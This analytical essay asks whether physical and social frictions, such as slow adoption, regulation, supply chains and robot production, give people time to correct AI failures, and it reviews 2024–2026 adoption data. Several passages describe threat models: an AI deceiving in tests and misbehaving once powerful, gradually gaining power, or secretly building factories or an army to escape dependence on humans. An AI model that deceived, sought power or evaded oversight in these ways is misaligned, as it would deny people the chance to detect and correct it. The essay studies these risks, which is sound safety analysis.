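# Do physical and social frictions give people time to correct AI failures?

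## The response window and the argument from friction

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Some researchers fear that a failure in such a system could grow into a catastrophe, whether it began as an error, misuse or the pursuit of a goal its makers never intended. A common reply is that failures will happen, but people should have time to notice and stop large-scale harm if it has to pass through enough friction. Friction is anything in the physical or social world that slows an action down, such as the years it takes to build a factory, the paperwork officials require or the need to persuade strangers. Whether people would have enough time depends on how long a failure takes to become irreversible and how long they take to respond.

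When a pan of oil catches fire on a stove, the cook has about a minute before the cupboards burn. The cook sees the fire at once but can still lose the kitchen, because finding a lid takes time. A pipe leaking inside a wall may take years to rot the beams, which is long enough to call a plumber, but the owner can still lose the house if nobody opens the wall.

### From onset to the point of no return

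Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or, in this case, a payment account. The agent starts to pay forged invoices, and the first wrong payment is the onset of the failure. Detection happens when someone able to act notices, and the time between onset and detection is the detection lag. If a clerk finds the account puzzling but can't block it and tells nobody, the lag continues. The next stage is the decision, in which someone has to work out what is going wrong, find out who may stop the agent, and choose to stop it. Freezing the account is containment, which means keeping the failure from spreading. Getting the money back is repair, a separate job that often takes much longer. The point of no return is the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm. For this company,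 it might be the day the account can no longer cover wages.

The response window runs from detection of a failure to the point of no return. The response time is the time people or automatic systems need, after detection, to decide, act and contain the failure. Correction succeeds only if the window is longer than the response time.

This test depends indirectly on detection lag. The time from a failure's onset to the point of no return is the lag plus the response window, so each day the failure goes unnoticed leaves one day less to deal with it. A failure that takes ten years to reach that point can leave a window of only a week if it is detected late enough.

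The physicist's habit of treating the response as one number hides the separate steps within it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could contribute to a civilizational disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the response into four steps: detect, understand, decide and intervene. They add that the steps can overlap, and that an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the problem. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a measured quantity passes a set limit, works this way. It shortens the response time by skipping the slowest steps, but it can cause some false alarms.

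They also warn in their paper that once other people and systems have acted on an AI system's bad outputs, switching it off may prevent further damage while the earlier consequences continue. The response time therefore runs until someone has contained the whole process, which can take much longer than switching off the AI system.

### How long a growing harm leaves

Many harms grow in proportion to their present size, as an infection does when each case produces new cases. For these the window has a simple formula. Let *H* be the size of the harm at detection, *T* the threshold at which it becomes irreversible, and *d* the doubling time, in which the harm becomes twice as large. After a time *t* the harm has grown to *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting that equal to *T* and solving for *t* gives

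window = *d* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the harm reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 90 times the size at detection, about 6.5 doublings remain, since six doublings multiply a quantity by 64 and seven by 128. The window is then about 65 seconds if the harm doubles every 10 seconds, 19.5 days if it doubles every 3 days, and 6.5 years if it doubles every year. Although all three failures grow by the same factor, only a machine could respond in time to the first. A company or agency that already had a plan might respond in time to the second, and a legislature could pass a law to address the third and still have years to enforce it.

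The formula can also be solved for the doubling time. At this ratio, an emergency team that needs two hours to contain a failure can cope only with harms that take longer than about eighteen and a half minutes to double.

Catching a harm at half the size adds exactly one doubling time to the response window, which is a year in the slowest case and ten seconds in the fastest. Catching it at a tenth of the size adds only 3.3 doubling times, or 33 seconds in the fastest case. Better monitoring therefore helps a lot with slow failures but very little with fast ones, unless it triggers an automatic response. By contrast, lengthening the doubling time extends the window in direct proportion, so slowing a harm from doubling every 3 days to every 6 doubles whatever window is left. Friction, where it exists, lengthens the doubling time without anyone having to act, so the argument from friction deserves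 serious consideration.

The formula doesn't fit every harm, because some growth levels off. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about AI development. Better AI may speed up AI research, but this feedback loop would not necessarily cause runaway growth, since computing power, energy, data and hardware can all limit it. When growth levels off, the formula understates the response window, and if it levels off below the threshold, the point of no return never arrives.

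Other harms increase in sudden steps. According to the same paper, a single action in a sufficiently vulnerable system could start failures that continue through existing dependencies, even with no AI still active. A measurement taken just before such a step would show almost no harm, and a doubling time estimated from earlier measurements would be useless for predicting it.

Some harms have no growth phase. When a secret leaks, the harm has already reached the threshold by the time anyone detects it, so the logarithm is zero and only prevention would have helped. Harm that accumulates at a steady rate leaves more time to respond than harm that grows exponentially. If each day adds as much harm as existed at detection, the total reaches 90 times that amount after 89 days, while harm that doubles daily gets there in about six and a half days.

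### The argument in four premises

Stated precisely, the friction argument rests on four premises:

1. An AI failure can cause serious harm only by way of physical or social steps, such as building, shipping, hiring, persuading or obtaining permission.
2. Those steps are slow compared with the time people need to respond.
3. The steps are visible, so that someone able to act notices the failure early.
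4. People will act in the time they have.

If all four conditions hold, the window is longer than the response time and people can correct the failure. The time between onset and the point of no return is longer because the failure requires physical and social steps, and those steps are slow. Visibility keeps the detection lag from using up that time, and willingness to act ensures that people eventually respond. If any one condition is false for a class of failure, the argument fails for that class, though perhaps not for others.

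In the best-known statement of the case, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it along the way. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*) that practical barriers make change in the physical world far slower than change in software.

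One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples combines the premises. Someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot takes the order literally, ignoring traffic laws or trying to steal. Its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Such a system would also have to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and its faults would appear there. The example depends heavily on the robot having to cross a real street, at a robot's speed, in front of witnesses who object. It would be much weaker for a system that doesn't have to move through the physical world or whose failures nobody sees.

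In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan whether he was assuming there would be a clear warning before it was too late if he was wrong about the balance between attackers and defenders. He said he was, and that if no warning came, the most likely cause would be too little of the right kind of measurement. Pressed on why he expected so much warning, he gave three reasons. First, progress will probably be continuous by default. Second, people can make it more continuous by the way they structure research. Third, without continuity, those who call for intervention would be asking for costly preparations against something nobody can see coming. The third is a reason to want warnings, and a fair point about what governments can justify to voters, but it isn't evidence that warnings will come. The first two imply that people will have to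 do part of the work of making danger visible in advance.

### Which premise each objection attacks

An obvious objection to the claim that serious harm needs physical or social steps is that software can damage other software, and a trading program can move a market, without any physical action. Sienicki and Sienicki, answering the argument that AI has no body, observe that a body is one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organizations and human operators. But harm that travels through organizations and operators still has to pass through people, who read slowly and ask questions, so the objection is strongest where every step happens inside machines.

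The claim that AI adoption will be slow draws the most criticism. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, argues that its defenders focus on the wrong adopters. The most cautious hospital and the most heavily regulated law firm could delay the replacement of every last job, but a disaster needs only one harmful use, and illegitimate uses do not wait for regulators or for customers to feel comfortable. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of legitimate use as well. It also points out that exponential growth is continuous but not necessarily slow. A harm that doubles every ten seconds grows as smoothly as one that doubles every year. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that adoption could in principle be too rapid for regulators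 to intervene in time, though when they wrote they had seen no such case in consequential tasks.

Even a slow failure defeats the argument from friction if it stays hidden, because people can't correct a problem they haven't noticed. Cotra worries that AI companies will use their systems mostly for AI research, so that the large changes happen inside a few firms and reach everyone else late and all at once. A system could also hide a failure through deception, by behaving well in tests and badly once it has acquired enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI itself will help solve.

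The remaining premise is that people will act. The AI Futures Project compares the decision about when to act on AI to the one people faced in early March 2020, when some extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and others held that a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. Its members think it was right to act on the best available guess instead of waiting for certainty that might come too late. In the formula, each doubling spent waiting for proof shortens the window by one doubling. The project's members concede that one could pick scares that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, so the comparison shows that waiting can do harm but not how often it does. They also doubt that monitoring and similar controls will work beyond the early stages, when AI is still close to human ability. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organization with the legal authority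 and physical means to stop a system may still hesitate because it has no other way to run an essential service.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes two ways superhuman AI with bad goals might take control of the future from humans. The AI could destroy humanity rapidly, or it could gradually gain power and resources until it controlled what happened next. The friction argument addresses only the rapid route. Someone who fears the gradual one can accept that every step is slow and still argue that people will fail to see where the steps lead, or will see it and go along.

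Critics of the argument from friction need to show more than rapid change. Sienicki and Sienicki consider a case where consequential changes to deployed AI systems arrive more often than people can assess them and respond adequately. They point out that this mismatch does not by itself show that the safeguards are inadequate, because a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready, and existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior. For example, an agent that cannot pay out more than a hundred dollars a day is tolerable however quickly it makes mistakes. A system can also be poorly controlled without any acceleration.

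The two camps disagree more about how long the premises will stay true than about whether they hold for today's tools. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including three of the *AI 2027* authors, agree that AI will behave broadly like earlier technologies until "strong AGI" arrives, by which they mean systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if such systems came into use within a decade, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experience to limit the speed of progress, because they think building strong AGI will require a long period of use outside the laboratory. The *AI 2027* authors expect AI to automate AI research first and then advance very quickly. Both sides consider rapid progress made in secret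 dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination.

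## Slow adoption by organizations and regulators

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change because a new technology must pass through several stages before it reaches ordinary work. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the social process by which people and firms gradually adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of each stage is limited, so a sudden advance in the laboratory doesn't cause a sudden change in the economy.

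### From the laboratory to the workplace

Invention faces fewer obstacles than the later stages, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it moves as fast as it appears to. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they sidelined the neural networks that today's systems use. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this limit because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. In their view, even if laboratories produced new methods arbitrarily fast, the effects would not appear until the methods were built into products and people used them.

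Innovation takes longer because developers have to learn how a product fails in real conditions, and in consequential work every failure does some harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this has taken more than two decades because safety limited how far engineers could scale up each round. Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every industry and, for complex tasks, in every firm.

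Members of the AI Futures Project answer that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. They conclude that self-driving cars took so long because current systems need far more data than people do, and they see no reason for that to remain true. Their reply weakens the case for a fixed limit but does less to address the harm from errors, since a fleet that learns on public roads still endangers the people on them.

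Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is about how slowly organizations adopt AI. In earlier work, they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these tools use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small set of variables that people picked by hand. None used transformers, the design behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay in adopting newer methods largely to safety, because more complicated models are harder to test for every situation in which they will be used.

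One example of the difficulty is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, built to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool appeared highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the variables the developers used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. This made the predictions look excellent on historical records, but a warning is useful only before the doctor has recognized the sepsis.

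The case supports caution, but it also exposes a weakness in the friction argument, because an industry that adopts technology slowly can still adopt faulty systems. Hospitals are among the most careful organizations, and the tool still reached patients before its fault was known.

Regulators also delay adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor find it credible that such rules will become too burdensome. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

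Adoption can also be slow where nobody's safety is at stake. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric motors barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from installing the motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. They had to learn how to do all of this by experiment.

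Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is an apparent exception to this pattern. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults used it, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most people used it rarely. It accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labor productivity by less than one percentage point. The comparison also favors chatbots, because a computer in the 1980s was expensive and anyone could try a chatbot for free. People still need time to change their habits, even when a company can make a product available to billions of them in a day.

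### Adoption in 2026

Those figures are now two years old. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the survey behind the 40% figure, shows that more than 60% of working-age adults used generative AI by August 2026. Growth at work is less clear. A Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), used the same survey to show that 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. The share was almost identical in August 2026.

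It would exaggerate the growth in the share of work hours spent using generative AI to compare 2026 figures with the 3.5% at the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the St. Louis Fed, one of the regional Federal Reserve banks, traces the survey back to the third quarter of 2024, when the share was already 4.1%. The bank's series reached 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, while the Harvard tracker gives 5.3% for August. One low reading isn't enough to tell whether growth has paused, particularly as weekly use at work was still rising in the spring.

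The main official source on business adoption is a Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 19.8% in early May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6% by early October. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) breaks the results down by firm size and finds much more use among large employers.

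| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 40% (August 2024) | 60.8% (August 2026) | Knight First Amendment Institute; Harvard University |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 40.7% (November 2025) | 40.5% (August 2026) | Allen; Harvard University |
| Share of work hours spent using it | 4.1% (third quarter of 2024) | 5.3% (August 2026) | St. Louis Fed; Harvard University |
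| Share of work hours it saves | 1.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 2.1% (August 2026) | St. Louis Fed; Harvard University |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) | Kent Applied |
| Firms with at least 250 employees that do so | about 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (early October 2026) | Willison |

The Census series goes back to September 2023, when only 3.7% of firms reported using AI, but the early and late figures don't measure the same thing. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use in any business function, which can include drafting emails. The series will break again on October 19, 2026, when the Bureau replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire. Willison discovered that an executive order led to this change.

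Estimates also vary widely with what researchers count. Allen reports that in late 2025, 18% of firms had adopted AI and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had. The two figures come from different surveys, but much of the gap arises because the firms that adopt AI most readily, those with at least 250 employees, make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on payments data held by the company Ramp. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) warns against treating that figure and the Census figures as measures of the same thing. Figures weighted by employment are the best starting point for estimating how many people a failure could reach.

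AI use remains limited, whichever measure is used. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to a summary of its results published by Equitable Growth, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data, finds that 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

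The effects on the economy are correspondingly modest. Workers estimate that AI saves them about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed put an earlier round of those estimates into a standard economic model and inferred that generative AI had raised labor productivity by 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. That figure relies on self-reported time savings, and nobody has measured the gain directly in output. In the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their headcount. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the rest were split about evenly between increases and cuts.

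Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the overall economy has therefore remained fairly accurate, even though AI has advanced enormously since they wrote it.

### The fastest adopters

Members of the AI Futures Project accept that many organizations will resist AI for as long as they can, but claim that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Their example is the social network X. Shortly before they wrote, X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

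The project's members add that individuals adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. When a hospital adopts a sepsis tool, its medical director sits through long meetings, pays the vendor millions of dollars, hires experts to connect the tool to other systems and sends doctors to be trained. But a doctor who wants a second opinion can open ChatGPT. The members cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They attribute the difference to the generality of language models, which people can consult much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, with almost nothing to install.

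Hours of use may be a poor measure of AI's importance. When the Trump administration announced tariffs in 2025, several news outlets reported that AI might have produced the rates, because popular chatbots recommended the same odd formula. The government denied it. If it did happen, a single session would have been enough to affect world trade.

Later evidence partly supports the claim about individuals. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* cites a news report that nearly half of US employees use AI tools their employers have banned. Allen agrees that unapproved use may still be a serious problem for organizations, but doubts that it explains much of the gap between surveys of firms and surveys of workers, since executives now also report high use. Use also appears somewhat lower in representative data than in the project's most striking figures. In late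 2025, 62% of workers in professional services, a sector that includes lawyers, used generative AI for their jobs.

Health care is the standard example of a cautious industry, yet Kent Applied put AI use among health care and social assistance businesses at 27.6% by early October 2026, above the national rate. The survey counts AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses AI to write appointment letters counts the same as one that uses it to choose treatments. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that their prediction was about uses like choosing treatments.

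The project's members think three groups matter most: AI companies, governments and militaries. The evidence on AI companies is by far the strongest. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its AI model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that went into the company's products. By mid-2026 the share was over 80%, according to The Decoder. In the October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had already said in January 2026 that he had not written any code himself for more than two months, Fortune (2026) reported.

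A company can thus reorganize its central activity around AI in less than two years, whereas factory owners took decades to reorganize around electricity. It is harder to establish how much Anthropic gained, partly because lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and a few months later the prospectus put the figure at more than 45 times. Anthropic doesn't define what it counts as a contribution, so the jump could partly reflect a change in measurement.

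A better indicator may be the share of research that AI carries out. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reports that Claude was doing 26% of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from practically none in February. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration imminent. Competition also gives the company little reason to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

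Averages hide the heaviest users. The typical American worker spends about two hours of a 40-hour week using generative AI, while Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with that one tool, according to Anthropic. An AI company using its own product faces less friction than any other adopter, because it has the expertise and the access and doesn't need an outside customer's approval. Its speed is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital will adopt AI, but it shows that diffusion isn't slow everywhere.

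The most aggressive adopters don't always win. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed its cars conservatively, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise moved faster and fell behind after regulators revoked its license, while Uber, which was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, also aggressive, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the poor safety records helped cause the failures. If they are right, markets and regulators can punish recklessness, at least when it happens on public streets and regulators can revoke a license. But a company that uses AI for its own research doesn't put passengers at risk, and the AI Futures Project's members point out that it faces little regulation.

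The evidence about governments and militaries is weaker. The project's members cite a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. Frequent use by officials is little evidence of which decisions AI affects, and a contract is better evidence that the department intends to use AI than that it does. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument doesn't cover military AI, which they exclude because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment.

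### Employers wait, but attackers don't have to

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the scope of their argument about slow diffusion in reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view of the labor market, noting that unemployment was below five percent and that even jobs that looked easy to automate were growing. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

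The authors answered that they had made two separate arguments. Their claim about jobs depends on diffusion. An employer who wants to replace staff with AI needs a finished product, has to reorganize the work around it and must satisfy regulators, all of which take time. Their claim about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society builds its resilience. They state that an attacker doesn't need to wait for organizations to adopt AI to cause harm.

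People who cite low adoption figures as a reason for calm about AI in general are drawing conclusions about criminals from evidence about employers. Attackers also don't have to wait long for access to advanced models. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models lag the most advanced ones by a few months at most, partly because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some attacks still require materials, equipment and practical skill, but these physical obstacles don't depend on how quickly companies adopt AI.

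Slow adoption can even make matters worse, because organizations are also slow to adopt defenses. The authors list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that lack adequate defenses and will be at real risk. Institutions like these take the longest to approve new tools. If an attacker can use a new model this month and a school district needs two budget cycles to buy protection, friction delays the defender but not the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about the long run. Earlier automated tools for finding software flaws were free to everyone and became core defensive tools, because defenders had better access to their own systems. They acknowledge that the transition was painful and that good defenses will require investment and planning.

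Governments have the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor write that decades of accumulated veto points and procedure have made ordinary policymaking hard for the US federal government. They were explaining why it has done so little to prepare, but an agency that can't approve a technology quickly may be equally slow to restrict one. The friction argument treats institutional slowness as an advantage because it delays adoption, but it also has to account for the harm when the same slowness delays a response.

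### Exposure and speed of failure

Slow adoption limits how many systems are exposed to a flaw while people learn what goes wrong. Suppose a flaw in the invoice-paying agent lets forged invoices through. If one company in ten uses the agent, at most one in ten can lose money this way, and if half use it, up to half can. A company that buys the agent three years later can learn from earlier buyers' losses, provided somebody has detected the flaw and made it public. When failures are independent and visible, slow adoption may be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

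Other companies' caution gives no extra response time to a company that has already adopted the agent. That company's response window depends on how quickly the agent pays and how much money is in the account. If the agent can empty the account in an hour, the company has at most an hour, however many other companies use the agent. In the formula for a growing harm, slow adoption reduces the number of places where the harm can start, but it doesn't lengthen the doubling time in any of them. If a failure can spread from one adopter to another, however, having fewer adopters leaves it fewer routes, and the total harm may grow more slowly.

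Slow adoption also provides no further delay once a system is in use. A firm may deliberate for two years before it connects a chatbot to its customer records, but the supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, leaving every customer with a version that none of them examined. Similarly, people had taken years to make X part of their daily lives, but the faulty Grok update reached them all at once. The company noticed within hours because the failure was conspicuous. If the update had instead made the chatbot slightly wrong about medicines, its users would have been just as exposed, but anyone would have been much less likely to notice.

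## Factories, robots and supply chains

A supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, but the chips it runs on have to be made in some of the most complicated factories in the world, which depend on mines, chemical plants and shipping. The chips also need constant electricity, and someone has to replace them when they fail. People still do much of this work, so an AI system that escaped human control would still depend on them.

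*Contra EY*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this dependence with a pencil. (EY is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.) The wood, graphite, lacquer and rubber come from several countries, and the post estimates that tens of millions of people help produce them. Chips are harder to make, and a commenter quoted in the post says a new one takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to get through a factory that already has the right machines. The commenter also rejects the idea that an AI system could simply hack a factory and have it make something else. No factory runs entirely without people, and even a highly automated one makes a fixed range of products until somebody physically adjusts the machines.

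In a January 2026 essay, Cotra described the point at which AI's dependence on human labor would end. AI would be self-sufficient once AI systems, combined with mines, factories, power plants and robots, could maintain and expand themselves without human labor. Her test is whether the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would have to maintain the power grid and their own buildings. At first they might grow by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies onto existing chips, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Today's systems are far from this, and Cotra guesses that they depend on tens of millions of people.

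This dependence could give people time in two ways. An AI system that planned ahead would have a reason to leave people alone until it could replace them, and it would struggle to build the replacement in secret. In a reader discussion on his site, Understanding AI, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers that tries to build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. On a remote island, the AI would first need a port and an airport, and governments would notice the deliveries.

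That argument is good against a secret factory but much weaker against a legal one. If robots are profitable, companies will build robot plants openly and local officials will compete to host them. People who see the plants being built will have no failure to report.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how long AI will depend on people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and that it might take only five. Lee thinks the chance of it within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

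Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University. The wheeled boxes carried lunch at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots are not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch doesn't earn much. He drew a similar lesson from Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

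Humanoid robots have further to go. They can dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, and their hands have far fewer touch sensors than human hands. Lee describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. For most tasks, he expects companies to buy a cheaper machine that does 90% of the job and pay a person to do the rest. These leftover tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for the last 1% of the work needs someone on site.

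Lee's last argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, as self-driving cars were. The history of remote control is solid evidence for this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material through mechanical arms since the late 1940s and have since performed surgery through machines. Amputees farm and weld with a prosthesis made of two rigid fingers on a cable. If a person can do skilled work through such crude equipment,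 the equipment isn't what stops a robot from doing it. But this argument doesn't address Lee's point about repair costs, because a robot that stacks shelves isn't worth its price if it needs constant maintenance, even though a surgeon's machine can be.

On tacit knowledge, Cotra replies that companies will train AI on what the Taiwanese workers do, because automating chip production would be so profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs, so that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that people will try, but he isn't sure the workers are what limits a chip plant's output.

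In Lee's thought experiment, the experts vanish before anyone has learned from them. A plant that automates gradually, while its workers are still there to correct the machines, could preserve much of what the workers know. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI system that suddenly tries to do without people, but a smaller one if companies spend ten years automating their plants for ordinary commercial reasons.

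### From ten thousand robots to a hundred million

Both debaters say they will watch how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee would take a rapid rise as a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots were mediocre.

Humanoid robot production is certainly rising, but counts differ widely. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use that year (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists two worldwide counts, of 19,100 and of more than 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The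 head of another Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

The count of 22,000 is almost four times the figure for a year earlier, so shipments are doubling about every six months. Denain and Rivière found the same rate for 2022 to 2025, but they warn against trusting it because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026) likewise cites the federation as saying that institutions and companies bought most of the robots to help develop AI models. Sales for research are weak evidence of how many robots employers would want as workers.

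If growth continues, though, output would rise from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million, a factor of 10,000, after about 13.3 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates, starting from either 10,000 or 40,000 robots a year.

| Output doubles every | Years to 100 million a year, from 10,000 | From 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 9 months | 10.0 | 8.5 |
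| 6 months | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 months | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The growth rate therefore matters much more than the disputed number of robots today. That number would reach 100 million in a little more than Cotra's ten years if it doubled every year, and well within ten years if it doubled every six months.

The number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as how many are made, and sales figures don't measure durability. If each robot lasts ten years, making 100 million a year eventually sustains a fleet of a billion. If each breaks after a week, as in Lee's example, and nobody repairs it, the same output keeps fewer than two million running at a time.

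Denain and Rivière also examine what could interrupt the doubling. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if spending is unconstrained, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can be faster. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current output of some types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière then consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand surges. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and might plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

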